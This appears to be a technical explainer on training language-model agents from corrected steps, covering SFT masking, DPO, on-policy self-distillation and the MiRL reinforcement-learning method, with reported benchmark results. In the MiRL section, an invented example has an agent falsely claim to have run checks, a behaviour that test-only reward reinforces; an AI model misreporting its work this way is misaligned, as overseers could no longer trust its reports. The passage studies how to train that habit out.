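A corrected action may be unsuitable for training even if it greatly improves the success rate. For example, a stronger model searching for a historical date may guess the right year and find the answer at once. Even if the model's prefix contained no hindsight, keeping the action because the guess was right lets knowledge of the outcome shape the training data. Training on many such examples would encourage guessing. A verifier that sees only the prefix can reject the lucky guess, provided it is told to check whether the agent had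 grounds for its choice.

### Corrections that teach recovery

A correction at step 3 teaches the photo agent to avoid the error. Developers can also write a correction for a prefix that already contains the error. At h_6, for example, the right action is to move the pictures back to `backup/`, which the agent can do because its own list records what it moved. The mistake stays in the prefix as context, and only the recovery becomes a training target.

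*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* generates recovery examples without locating an error. The agent starts to fix a software bug, and a stronger model takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns and finishes the task. The harness converts the earlier steps into the stronger model's usual format but does not reveal that another model wrote them. In one run, the agent failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The stronger model then found it, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the problem.

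The researchers keep only runs that pass the tests, and they train only on the stronger model's part of each run. They can filter this way because the stronger model finishes the task, whereas DAgger's step-by-step labels do not show where an action would have led. With this change, however, DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

In the main experiment, the agent had 32 billion parameters and the stronger model was Claude-3.7-Sonnet. The agent solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training on a mixture of runs with a takeover and complete runs by the stronger model worked better than training on either kind alone. Using 961 of each raised the agent's score to 39.0%, 4.6 points higher than training on 2,000 complete runs. Using the 961 takeover runs with 2,000 complete runs raised it to 40.0%.

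Including the agent's own opening steps as training targets removed nearly all of the gain, lowering the score from 40.0% to 31.8%. These steps were not good examples, even though they came from runs that eventually passed the tests. Including them made no difference for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter agent.

Passing the tests was also a poor filter for the stronger model's steps, because some successful runs contained long loops in which a model repeated the same action or kept reading files. The researchers removed a run if it contained three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This removed only 3.6% of the runs for the larger agent and 8.5% for the smaller one, but leaving them in lowered their scores by 3.6 and 6 points respectively. With those runs left in, the smaller agent scored 11% on a set of software problems, down from 13.3% before training.

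A random takeover does not always produce a recovery example, because the agent may have done well up to that point and left the stronger model nothing to correct. Mistakes should accumulate over time, so the researchers tested whether later takeovers were more useful. With equal numbers of examples, the trained agent scored 31% for takeovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. Later takeovers did better, but the difference between the lowest and highest scores is only about eight problems out of 500. Placing the takeover just after a known error would test more directly whether recovery examples are more useful.

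Methods that correct the error itself may give the agent little practice at recovery. Jiang and colleagues end each repair with the corrected decision and propose, as future work, letting the agent continue in a simulator. When Tian and colleagues' judge catches a wrong step, they replace it before the agent can carry it out, so the prefixes they collect contain few uncorrected errors. Their agent faces the consequences of its mistakes only when it continues from those prefixes during training. CSO can include recovery because it tries alternatives at every step of a failed run, including steps after the first error.

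For a deployed agent, how much each kind of correction helps depends on the error. Recovery matters most for errors that training cannot fully remove but the agent can still undo. After an irreversible error, such as deleting the 140 pictures, the best remaining action may be to stop and tell the user, so most of the benefit comes from correcting step 3.

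## Building demonstrations and preference pairs from corrected steps

Developers first store each verified correction as a record, because they can turn it into several kinds of training example. Jiang and colleagues keep six items in the record: the prefix, the operating context (the procedures, tools and prompt in force at the time), the original action, the corrected action, the diagnosis, and a link to the source case. Step 3 of the photo-library run would give the record below. Its version number and identifiers are invented.

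| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Prefix (h_2) | The exact request before step 3: the instruction, tool definitions and generation settings, then steps 1 and 2 with their outputs |
| Original action | Reasons that pictures with the same name are duplicates, and writes the shared names to a list |
| Corrected action | Reasons that the instruction asks for byte-identical pictures, so names are not enough, and lists the pictures whose checksums match |
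| Diagnosis | The agent took a shared name as proof of identical content, and nothing in h_2 supports that |
| Policy version | Agent instructions, version 12 |
| Source case | Run 0417, step 3, with a hash of the logged output |

A demonstration consists of h_2 followed by the corrected action. A preference pair consists of h_2 and both actions, with the one that compares checksums marked as preferred. Neither example includes the last three items, which are for the developers. They use the diagnosis to recheck a doubtful correction, the source case to trace it, and the policy's version number to find every record that follows the same rules. The policy text itself is already in the prefix because the model received it with the request.

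Jiang and colleagues then check that the training software feeds the model the same request it received in production. They compare hashes of the two requests, confirm that the prompt ends where the agent's next message would begin, and treat any truncation as an error. If the software cut the start of h_2 to save space, the words "byte-identical" might disappear, and the example would teach the model to compute checksums for no visible reason. They separately rerun the old model from the prefix to see whether it repeats the error.

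### The SFT loss and its mask

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let y_1, …, y_n be the tokens of the demonstration, and let the mask m_k be 1 if token k belongs to the corrected action and 0 otherwise. The SFT loss is

L_SFT(θ) = −(1/Z) Σ_k m_k log π_θ(y_k | y_1, …, y_{k−1}), with Z = Σ_k m_k.

θ is the model's parameters, log is the natural logarithm, and π_θ(y_k | …) is the probability the model assigns to token k given all earlier tokens. With many demonstrations, both sums run over all of them. If a corrected action had three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss would be (0.105 + 2.303 + 0.223)/3 = 0.877. Most of this comes from the unlikely second token, which at step 3 might be the word where the reasoning turns from the pictures' names to their contents.

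The model still reads the whole prefix, but the mask keeps it out of the loss. Tool outputs belong outside the loss because the agent never has to write them. Without the mask, much of the training on h_2 would go into predicting picture names, and the model might learn to make up tool results when it should wait for real ones. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) masks the task description and the observations when training on expert runs, and includes every action in the loss.

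A single correction needs a stricter mask, which also excludes the agent's earlier actions. Steps 1 and 2 of the photo-library run are sound, but a reviewer who accepts a step as "not the error" hasn't recommended imitating it. Without the stricter mask, a run that yields several records would also have its opening steps counted once for each record. In the experiment with random takeovers described above, training on the agent's own opening steps removed nearly all of the larger agent's gain.

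The corrected action replaces the original error in the demonstration for step 3, but the error remains in the prefix of a recovery example that starts from h_6. SFT raises the probability of every token included in the loss, so unless the error is masked, this example would teach the model to make the mistake as well as to repair it.

### The DPO loss for two actions after the same prefix

SFT uses only the corrected action. DPO also uses the original, as an action to make less likely. Write h for the prefix, a⁺ for the corrected action and a⁻ for the original. The loss for one pair is

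L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β [ log (π_θ(a⁺ | h) / π_ref(a⁺ | h)) − log (π_θ(a⁻ | h) / π_ref(a⁻ | h)) ] ).

- π_θ(a | h) is the probability that the model in training gives to action a after prefix h, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- π_ref(a | h) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
- The logarithm of their ratio, or log-ratio, is positive if training has made the action more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
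- β is a positive constant that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The quantity inside σ is the margin. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Song and colleagues, following the original DPO paper, derive the formula from a goal in reinforcement learning. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty of β times the model's divergence from the reference. For the policy that achieves this best, the reward of an action is

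r(h, a) = β log (π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)) + β log Z(h),

where Z(h), unrelated to the Z in the SFT loss, depends only on the prefix. A standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that a⁺ is better than a⁻ equal to σ(r(h, a⁺) − r(h, a⁻)). Subtracting the two rewards cancels β log Z(h), and the negative logarithm of what remains is the DPO loss. If the two actions followed different prefixes, the terms would not cancel. Nobody could compute them in practice either, since Z(h) is a sum over every possible action.

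The table works through one pair with β = 0.5. The last column shows a different result of training with the same loss.

| | At the start | After training | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the corrected action | 0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Log-ratio of the original action | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Probability of the corrected action, relative to the start | 1 | 1.49 | 0.61 |
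| Probability of the original action, relative to the start | 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the margin is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474. The corrected action is now about 1.5 times as likely as before, and the original action is about half as likely.

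### When the corrected action becomes less likely

In the last column of the table, the loss has fallen just as far, but the model is now less likely to produce the corrected action than before training. Both actions have lost probability to other actions, which could include matching by file size or giving up. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it is the same for this result as for the good one.

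The preference loss constrains the model even less when the two actions differ only by a small edit. Suppose both actions begin with the same twenty tokens. The model assigns these tokens the same probabilities in both actions, so their contributions to the loss cancel exactly. This usefully focuses the loss on the point where the actions diverge, but the shared opening can become less likely without increasing the loss.

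In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research for this weakness of DPO. They consider it a particular problem for agents because correct actions are much rarer than incorrect ones, so probability taken from one wrong action can easily go to another. They offer this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. Jiang and colleagues' DPO-trained agent began handing customers to a human in its first turn, which would fit this pattern, but they do not report the action probabilities that could confirm it.

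Xiong and colleagues address this by adding an SFT loss on the better run. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a weight of 0.1. For the pair in the table, an SFT term of that weight on the corrected action's total log-probability would make the loss 0.09 higher for the bad result than for the good one, because the corrected action's log-ratio differs by 0.9 between them. Jung and colleagues found similar scores with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so the exact value may not matter much. They leave out the SFT term when both runs in a pair are failures, because it would train the model to reproduce the less bad failure. Developers can also watch for the problem by plotting each action's log-ratio separately during training.

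### Faults in the pairs

A pair should differ only in the decision that went wrong, but a correction written by a stronger model may also be longer and more polished. Suppose the corrected action has 300 tokens and the original 30, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The log-ratios become 3 and 0.3. With β at 0.5, the margin is 1.35 and the loss falls to 0.23, although the model has learned nothing about checksums. Real training won't raise all tokens equally, but this calculation shows how the model could lower its loss by favouring long answers.

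The minimal edits that Jiang and colleagues require should reduce such differences. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares sequences of several actions and makes both sequences the same length, but it measures length in actions, so one sequence can still contain much more text than the other. A simple test is to count how often a crude rule, such as choosing the longer text, picks the corrected action. If the rule works in nine pairs out of ten, the model can learn it too.

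In other pairs the original action was acceptable. Suppose an agent compares the pictures byte by byte at step 3 and fails only because it later forgets to write the report. If a locator wrongly identifies step 3 as the cause, a reviewer may replace a slow but correct method with checksums. SFT on this record would do little harm, since checksums are also a good choice, but DPO would make the byte-by-byte comparison less likely. A preference pair therefore needs evidence that the original action was wrong and that the correction is right.

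Xiong and colleagues look for this evidence by running five continuations after each of the two actions. They keep a pair only if the average reward is lower after the agent's action than after the expert's by more than a set threshold, and the agent's run also ended with a lower reward than the expert's. On household tasks, which either succeed or fail, the threshold is 0.5, so the expert's action needs at least three more successes out of five. If both actions led to success half the time, a pair would still pass this test by chance in 5.5% of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.1, one extra success would be enough, and 38% would pass by chance. Requiring the agent's run to end with a lower reward removes some of these false pairs.

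### Repeated cases and changing policies

A few kinds of failure can make up most of a training set. In Meituan's logs, repeated requests for a human and formulaic words of comfort are common, and their repairs are almost identical. Jiang and colleagues therefore cap the records for each narrow type of case, typically at two for repeated requests for a human and five for similar comforting replies. They keep every distinct error that combines several faults, and they do not reweight or duplicate any records afterwards.

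Their final model trained on 280 records, so if 50 of them had been nearly identical, they would have made up 18% of the training data. But a cap also discards information about how common each failure is, so a failure that affects hundreds of customers may have the same two records as one that affects a handful. Their experiments don't vary the caps, so it's unclear whether two records are enough to correct the common failure. Jung and colleagues limit repetition with weights instead. When one task yields several pairs of an expert run and an agent's run, the weights of these pairs add up to 1, so the task doesn't dominate the others.

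The records also span several revisions of the business's procedures. Jiang and colleagues keep records made under old procedures unchanged, because each correction already follows the policy in its own prefix. Training on several versions should teach the model to follow the policy it reads, whereas a model trained on one version might memorise rules that will soon change. The deployed model needs to follow the policy it reads because a procedure can change between rounds of training, and the model then has only the new text in its prompt to rely on.

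Suppose the July policy lets the agent refund a cold meal immediately, and the September policy requires a photograph first. If two customers make the same complaint, one in each month, the July correction issues the refund and the September correction asks for a photograph. With the policy in the prefix, the model can learn from the two records that the answer depends on the rule. Without it, the records would contradict each other. Deduplication should keep both records, even though the customers' messages are the same.

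Jiang and colleagues argue for this mixture but acknowledge that they have not measured its benefit. They test each new model only on the latest procedures, so they do not know whether it would still follow an earlier version placed in its prompt. The mixture could also fail if most records follow one version. If 270 of 280 records followed the July rule, a model could do well on them by always issuing the refund and ignoring the procedure in its prompt.

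### From whole runs to steps and groups of steps

The earliest of these methods for agents, ETO (Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization), appeared in March 2024. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned an agent on expert runs, then had it attempt the training tasks. They paired each failed run with the expert's run on the same task and trained the agent on these pairs with DPO. On two of the three benchmarks, they repeated the process with the new agent. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, ETO raised the average reward from 67.4 to 73.8 on familiar kinds of task and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ones.

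The two runs in an ETO pair share only the task instruction, so the loss covers everything the agent did, including its sound steps. If the expert began the photo-library task with the same folder-listing command as the agent, that step would cancel out of the loss, but if the commands differed slightly, the agent would also be trained to prefer the expert's version.

IPR (Iterative step-level Process Refinement), which Xiong and colleagues published three months later, starts the comparison further into the run than ETO does. The agent receives the first part of an expert's run, chooses the next action itself and finishes the task. If its action passes the reward test, the pair contrasts everything the expert did from that step on with everything the agent did. Both sides still contain many actions. IPR's loss combines these pairs with pairs of whole runs and an SFT term. With Llama-2-7B,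 IPR averaged 69.4 on three benchmarks, versus 66.4 for ETO and 60.6 for SFT alone.

The prefixes in IPR come from experts, so the agent never starts from the results of its own earlier mistakes. Critical Step Optimization and the records of Jiang and colleagues instead use prefixes from the agent's own runs and contrast two single actions.

Gao and colleagues reran ETO and IPR in October 2025 with newer models and found almost no difference between the two methods. Their own method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), uses both kinds of pair and adds a third, which contrasts short groups of consecutive actions. The scores in the table average six measures from three benchmarks, with three runs for each method.

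| Method | What the pairs contrast | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No pairs | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO | Whole runs | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR | Whole runs, and the rest of the run after a shared prefix | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL | The same as IPR, and groups of actions | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Gao and colleagues argue that a single step is often too small a unit. To fetch an apple, a household agent has to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple out, and none of these actions achieves much by itself. Estimates of a single step's value are also noisy when each is based on only a few continuations. Their method, HPL, has GPT-4o divide each expert run into subtasks. For each subtask, the agent generates an alternative with the same number of actions from the same prefix, and HPL uses five continuations to estimate how good each version is. Training starts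 with short subtasks where one version is clearly better, then adds longer subtasks and closer comparisons.

Dividing the runs by meaning helped only a little, since cutting them into blocks of three actions still gave 66.3 with the larger model. The order of training mattered more. In a separate comparison, presenting all the groups at once lowered the score from 67.8 to 65.3, still above IPR. Removing the group pairs hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds.

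The theory behind HPL is less convincing than the experiments. Gao and colleagues prove that groups of actions of suitable length make the training loss much less variable while adding little bias. The proof assumes that the groups are shorter than the run and that rewards are discounted for each step of delay. They also say that their benchmarks, which give a reward only at the end, need very little discounting. With a discount of 1% per step, a maximum reward of 1, their β of 0.3 and an allowed bias of 0.1, their formula requires groups of 637 actions, but runs on their household tasks have at most 30.

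In work that first appeared in November 2025, Jung and colleagues still paired whole runs but changed the source of the rejected run. They argue that an agent's own failures are often too crude to teach it much, so they train a second agent only on failures, to prefer those with a higher reward. Its runs then serve as rejected examples for the main agent. One task was to buy a machine-washable curtain of a given size and price. The agent trained with ETO bought an early search result without checking that it was washable, and earned a reward of 0.50. The second agent filtered several products by washability, size and price and still failed, but earned 0.75.

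The share of failures with a reward above 0.6 rose from 5.4% to 14.1% on ScienceWorld and from 22.7% to 25.0% on the WebShop shopping benchmark. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the main agent's average score was 66.3, compared with 59.5 under ETO. Having a second model does not seem to explain the whole gain. When another agent trained in the usual way replaced the failure agent, Llama-2 scored 62.8 on WebShop, compared with 66.7 under the full method.

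This method needs a graded reward, which a deployed agent rarely has. But developers can also find a near miss among the rejected corrections for a single step, such as the one that computed checksums only for pictures with shared names. Pairing that correction with the full comparison would teach a finer distinction than pairing the full comparison with matching by name, and could be useful once the agent has stopped relying on names alone. Developers would first have to remove the number 140 from the rejected correction, since the model could otherwise use that number alone to tell the two actions apart.

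### Keeping training cases out of the test

Developers should divide the source cases into training and test sets before they build any records, because a test on the cases used for training would mainly show whether the model has memorised their corrections. The photo-library run could yield one record at step 3 and another at h_6, and dividing the records instead of the cases could put these two in different sets, so that the same folders appear in both. Near-identical conversations from different customers create the same problem, so developers need to look for duplicates across the two sets as well as within each.

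Jiang and colleagues take training failures from real conversations and use a program to compile the test from the latest written procedures. They test every version of the model on the same 559 simulated cases. Training and test prompts can contain the same procedures. This overlap is intended, because the agent is supposed to apply rules it has seen to new customers.

A test set can also lose its independence when it is used to choose between models, even if none of its cases enter the training data. Jiang and colleagues tried four versions of their final training loss, scored all four models on the 559 cases and deployed the one with the best combined score. The best of four scores is likely to be partly luck, so it probably overstates the model's quality a little. Choosing the version on one set of cases and reporting its score on another would avoid this.

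## Training on the model's own outputs at the failed step

With demonstrations and preference pairs, a person or a model writes the corrected action before training begins, and the agent trains on the same text in every pass through the data. Other methods reuse only the prefix and have the current model write a new action for it each time. The training signal then comes from an assessment of that action.

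### Why a good correction can be a bad target

The current model may sometimes make the same decision as a correction but hardly ever produce its text. Suppose another model writes a 40-token correction for step 3 of the photo-library run. Three tokens express the change from names to contents, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.05. The other 37 are wording in an unfamiliar style, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.3. The SFT loss, summed over the text, is about 53.5, and 83% of it comes from the wording, so most of the training would go into making the agent write like the other model. If the agent had phrased the same decision in its own way, with a probability of 0.8 for each wording token, the loss would be about 17.2, and 48% of it would come from the wording.

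Such changes also affect the agent's behaviour everywhere else, because the same weights produce all of it. A large, varied set of demonstrations helps preserve that behaviour by covering many ordinary situations, but a few hundred corrections cover very few, and the loss doesn't constrain how the model acts after prefixes outside the training set.

*PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, measured how far SFT disturbs unrelated skills. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on expert runs from one kind of agent task at a time, then tested it on eight benchmarks outside those tasks, including mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. Scores fell by 9.8 points on average. The average drop was 4.0 points after training on customer-service conversations and 5.5 after software tasks, while training on web browsing did almost no harm. Training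 on terminal tasks accounted for most of the loss, and cut the score on one mathematics competition from 86.0% to 21.6%. Training on fixed texts can evidently do serious harm to unrelated skills, but the amount of harm depends on the data.

### How self-distillation scores the model's own action

Jiang and colleagues train their customer-service agent with on-policy self-distillation, a method from earlier work on reasoning models. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Here the student and teacher are the same model, and only their input differs.

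1. The student receives the exact prefix from the log and samples a new action. The action is a single turn, which may contain a tool call.
2. The teacher is a copy of the model, frozen at the start of the training round. It receives the same prefix with a note added to its system message. The note gives the diagnosis, the procedure in force at the time and the verified repair.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's action from left to right and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
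4. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and training adjusts only the student.
5. When the same record comes up again, the student samples another action.

The corrected action therefore influences training only through the teacher's probabilities, so the student never has to reproduce its wording. The student's input doesn't include the note in training or in use, so the student has to learn to make the better decision from the prefix alone.

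The loss builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At one position in the student's action, let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's. Let S be the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely. The loss at that position is

ℓ = max(u, 0), where u = Σ_{v in S} q(v) log (q(v) / p(v)).

The deployed version uses K = 32, so the teacher has to supply only 32 tokens and their probabilities at each position, whereas a full KL divergence would sum over the whole vocabulary. The batch loss is the average of ℓ over all the tokens the student generated.

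For a small example with K = 2, suppose the student is at step 3 of the photo-library run and has just written "Two pictures are duplicates if they have the same". The teacher, which has read the diagnosis, gives "contents" a probability of 0.7 and "name" 0.2. The student gives them 0.3 and 0.5. Then

u = 0.7 log (0.7 / 0.3) + 0.2 log (0.2 / 0.5) = 0.593 − 0.183 = 0.41.

Reducing this loss makes "contents" more likely and "name" less likely. At positions that the note does not affect, such as the spelling of a folder's name, the two models give nearly the same probabilities and the loss is close to zero. This is the main difference from SFT on a fixed text, where every unfamiliar word adds to the loss.

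Jiang and colleagues take the maximum of u and zero, which they call a floor, because u leaves out the rest of the vocabulary and can become negative. If the student gave "contents" 0.65 and "name" 0.30, u would be about −0.03. Without the floor, training could lower the loss further by moving all the probability off the remaining tokens, until the student gave "contents" 0.78 and "name" 0.22. The floor stops the update at that position once u reaches zero.

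If the student samples "name" and continues, the teacher must assign probabilities to the words that follow a mistake it would have avoided. It may assign higher probability to words that retract the mistake, such as "but a name alone proves nothing". The student could then learn to correct itself mid-sentence as well as to choose better initially. This is an inference from the method, and Jiang and colleagues do not report whether it happens.

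### What the method needs and where it can fail

The student can learn without first producing a correct action, because the loss compares probabilities. With a method that rewards only good samples, the student learns nothing from a prefix where every sample is bad. Self-distillation also doesn't require restoring the machine, since it doesn't execute the student's tool calls.

This method needs a teacher that can use the note. If the teacher still chooses "name" after reading the note, its probabilities contain no correction for the student to learn. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest other remedies for missing knowledge, such as revising the written procedure or collecting new demonstrations. Developers can test a record with little effort by having the teacher write an action with the note in its prompt and checking whether the action is right.

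The note can also reintroduce hindsight. In the example of the food order that nobody had collected, a diagnosis might mention that the meal was already packed. The verifier would keep that fact out of the repair, but the teacher could still give more probability to words like "ready". Jiang and colleagues require the guidance in a diagnosis to be usable with the information the agent had at the time. It is best to leave all facts about the outcome out of the note.

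They rejected reinforcement learning because they had no good reward. Most customers never rate a conversation, and those who do may be rating the courier or the food. A program can check that a tool call has the right format, but that has little to do with customer satisfaction. A language-model judge could score conversations, but an agent can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

### Three ways of training on the same repairs

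The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained the fourth updated version of their 31-billion-parameter agent on the same repairs in three separate runs, using SFT, DPO and self-distillation. They tested the resulting models on the 559 simulated conversations, in which a language model plays the customer and a program tracks the order. The agent passes a case if it takes the required steps, does nothing the rules forbid and leaves the order in the right state. They also inspected the same conversations for failures, including poor replies that don't affect whether the agent passes.

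| Training | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting version) | 95.17% | 4.11% |
| SFT on the repairs | Unusable model | Not tested |
| DPO on the repairs and the original errors | 15.1% | 1.88% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 1.97% |

In a trial on a single case, the SFT model issued tool calls without stopping, so it was not run on the full test. The DPO model handed customers to a human in its first turn, which left most requests unresolved. Its low rate of confirmed failures, which would have ranked it first on any metric that counts only errors, is misleading because an agent that hands over immediately has few chances to make a mistake.

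Self-distillation cut the confirmed failures from 23 cases to 11. However, the trained model passed about six fewer cases than the starting version, and with one training run it is hard to tell whether this small loss is real.

Jiang and colleagues also compared four versions of the self-distillation loss. With each version, they trained the student on 280 repair records for three passes, or 210 updates of four records each. The student sampled one action per record in each pass, so each run used only 840 sampled actions.

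| Direction of the divergence | Tokens compared (K) | Floor | Cases passed | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 128, plus one group for all others | Not needed | 90.9% | 10 |
| Forward | 128 | Yes | 93.0% | 16 |
| Forward | 128 | No | 94.1% | 14 |
| Forward (deployed) | 32 | Yes | 94.1% | 11 |

The formula above is the forward direction, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. In the two-token example, its largest term comes from "contents", the word the student should use more. The reverse direction weights each token by the student's probability, so its largest term comes from "name", the word the student should use less. That may explain why the reverse version made slightly fewer errors but also resolved fewer cases. But the reverse version also differed from the deployed version in K and in how it treated the other tokens, so the experiment doesn't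 isolate the effect of direction.

Removing the floor helped when K was 128, but the deployed version has a floor, and nobody tested K = 32 without one. Jiang and colleagues also did not fully finalise the separate rounds of review that produced the failure counts, and they warn against drawing conclusions from a difference of a few cases. None of the four versions broke the agent, which is the more useful result. Self-distillation seems to tolerate changes to its settings, at least on this task.

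### Why DPO helped a research agent and broke a service agent

Jiang and colleagues conclude that fixed texts fail when the data are this scarce. They don't blame SFT in general, since the same kind of loss had trained the first version of their agent without trouble on about fifty times as much data from past conversations. But Li and colleagues also trained on fixed texts with Critical Step Optimization, and DPO raised their agent's score on research questions from 35.9% to 49.5%. In both studies, a stronger model wrote the preferred action, and the rejected action was the agent's own error. The use of fixed texts by another model therefore can't fully explain the failure that Jiang and colleagues saw.

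CSO built 671 preference pairs, only 2.4 times the 280 records in the loss ablation. A threshold for stable training could lie between those numbers, but neither study varied the amount of data to look for one. CSO also trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters.

The studies differ more in what they report about settings. Li and colleagues set β to 0.5 and trained for up to two rounds, with the latest model as the reference each time. Jiang and colleagues state that SFT and DPO had the same starting model, repairs and training budget as self-distillation. In describing the comparison, they don't give a β for DPO or mention searching over learning rates, adding an SFT term to DPO or mixing older conversations into the data, though they tried four versions of their own loss. An equal budget is fair in one sense, but 210 updates that suit self-distillation may be far too many for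 SFT on a fixed text, because the self-distillation loss fades once the student agrees with the teacher, while the SFT loss keeps pushing the model toward the exact wording.

The SFT failure in particular looks more severe than one would expect from 280 examples. A model may never stop calling tools if its training loss left out the end-of-turn marker. Jiang and colleagues describe careful checks of the training data before the self-distillation runs, including a one-step trial, but they don't say whether they ran an equivalent trial on the SFT data. There is no direct evidence of this fault, but it is one of the things a developer should rule out before giving up on SFT.

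The tasks differ too. A customer-service agent can always hand the conversation to a human, and a small shift toward that action in the first turn ends almost every conversation before the agent can solve anything. A research agent has no equally easy way to stop. The service agent also started at 95%, so it had little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse, whereas the research agent started at 36%. Both benchmarks for CSO test research with tools, so they would not show damage to other skills.

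The form of the pairs may also be a cause. Jiang and colleagues keep their repairs minimal, so the two actions in a pair often share most of their text, and DPO can then make both less likely, as explained earlier. Minimal repairs may therefore be poor training data for DPO, even though they may be ideal for telling a teacher what to change. CSO instead pairs an action with a separately written alternative.

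Self-distillation worked in the experiment where SFT and DPO, with the settings used, did not. This doesn't show that SFT and DPO must fail on a few hundred repairs. Varying the learning rate, β and the number of updates on the same 280 records would largely show whether they can work, as would comparing how many of the preferred and rejected actions hand the customer over.

### Reinforcement learning from just before a recurring error

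Where tests exist, developers can let the model continue from the prefix and reward it based on the result. Tian and colleagues do this in MiRL (misbehavior-driven reinforcement learning). They collect the model's errors by running it on training tasks with tests, a stage they call error profiling, rather than taking them from a deployment log.

Qwen3.5-4B attempted each of the 2,017 tasks twice, with a larger model repairing errors along the way, and these runs produced a record of 12,746 wrong steps. Claude Opus 5 then read batches of these steps and proposed types of error. It was instructed that each type must be common enough to matter and that its examples must share one habit, so that learning to avoid the habit in half of them would carry over to the other half.

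The error type "Repeats a command that just failed, unchanged" meets both conditions because it describes a single habit that occurs often. "Runs a tool on input it cannot accept" is too broad, since each example requires knowing a different fact about a different tool. "Uses openssl x509 on a public key" describes a single habit, but one that almost never occurs. Tian and colleagues kept each type that made up at least 1% of the errors. The eight types they kept covered 52.1% of all wrong steps, and at least one appeared in 75.4% of the tasks.

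The other half of the errors are a long tail of task-specific mistakes, which MiRL does not target directly. In the photo-library run, the false claim at step 8 belongs to the most frequent type, but the mistake that caused the failure, matching by file name, might be in the tail. Profiling finds the model's common errors, which are not always the ones that made a given user's task fail.

Each training prefix ends just before one of the eight errors. Rerunning the prefix restores the machine, and the model then continues from that point 16 times. The reward is again r = r_o ∧ r_e, where r_o is the result of the tests and r_e is the judge's verdict on whether the model avoided the error. The algorithm weights each continuation by its reward minus the group's average.

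An invented example shows what the judge adds. The larger model has corrected step 3, so `dupes/` holds the right pictures at h_7, and the agent is about to submit. Of 16 continuations, 14 pass the tests, but the agent really runs checks in only 5 of those and falsely claims to have run them in the other 9. In the remaining 2, the agent damages the report and fails.

| Continuation | Number | Weight with tests alone | Weight with tests and judge |
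|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, passes | 9 | +0.125 | −0.3125 |
| Real check, passes | 5 | +0.125 | +0.6875 |
| Damaged report, fails | 2 | −0.875 | −0.3125 |

With tests alone, training makes the false claim more likely. Adding the judge reverses that and gives the honest check a large positive weight.

### What MiRL gained, and from which part

Tian and colleagues compared MiRL with four other agents on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 terminal tasks. All five started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. MiRL and three of the others trained on 189 tasks each. The fourth, TMax-4B, is an existing agent whose developers drew its training tasks from a pool of 14,600.

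| Agent | Where training attempts start | What earns reward | Terminal-Bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No further training | None | 32.8% |
| TMax-189 | Beginning of the task | Passing the tests | 43.4% |
| PivotRL | Selected steps of recorded runs | An acceptable next action, mainly by a judge's verdict | 47.2% |
| TMax-4B | Beginning of the task | Passing the tests | 47.4% |
| RaR+ | Beginning of the task | A weighted mix of the tests and a judge's rating of the whole run | 47.6% |
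| MiRL | Just before a recurring error | Passing the tests and avoiding the error | 51.8% |

The lead is smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. MiRL scored 21.3% and TMax-4B 20.6%, and the best of the three methods with 189 tasks was 2.2 points behind MiRL. With 16 further runs of each agent, MiRL averaged 21.1%, TMax-4B 20.2% and RaR+ 19.7%. Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so MiRL's lead over TMax-4B could easily be due to chance.

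The second benchmark is also fairer, because Tian and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite. Choosing this way tends to inflate scores on that benchmark. They did this for every agent they trained, so the comparison among those agents is less affected than the scores themselves. They also trained each agent only once.

They then built MiRL up from ordinary reinforcement learning, adding one part at a time.

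| Version | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts at 189 random tasks, rewarded by tests | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| The same on the 189 tasks where the errors occurred | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Attempts start just before the errors | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The judge's verdict also counts | 51.8% | 21.3% |

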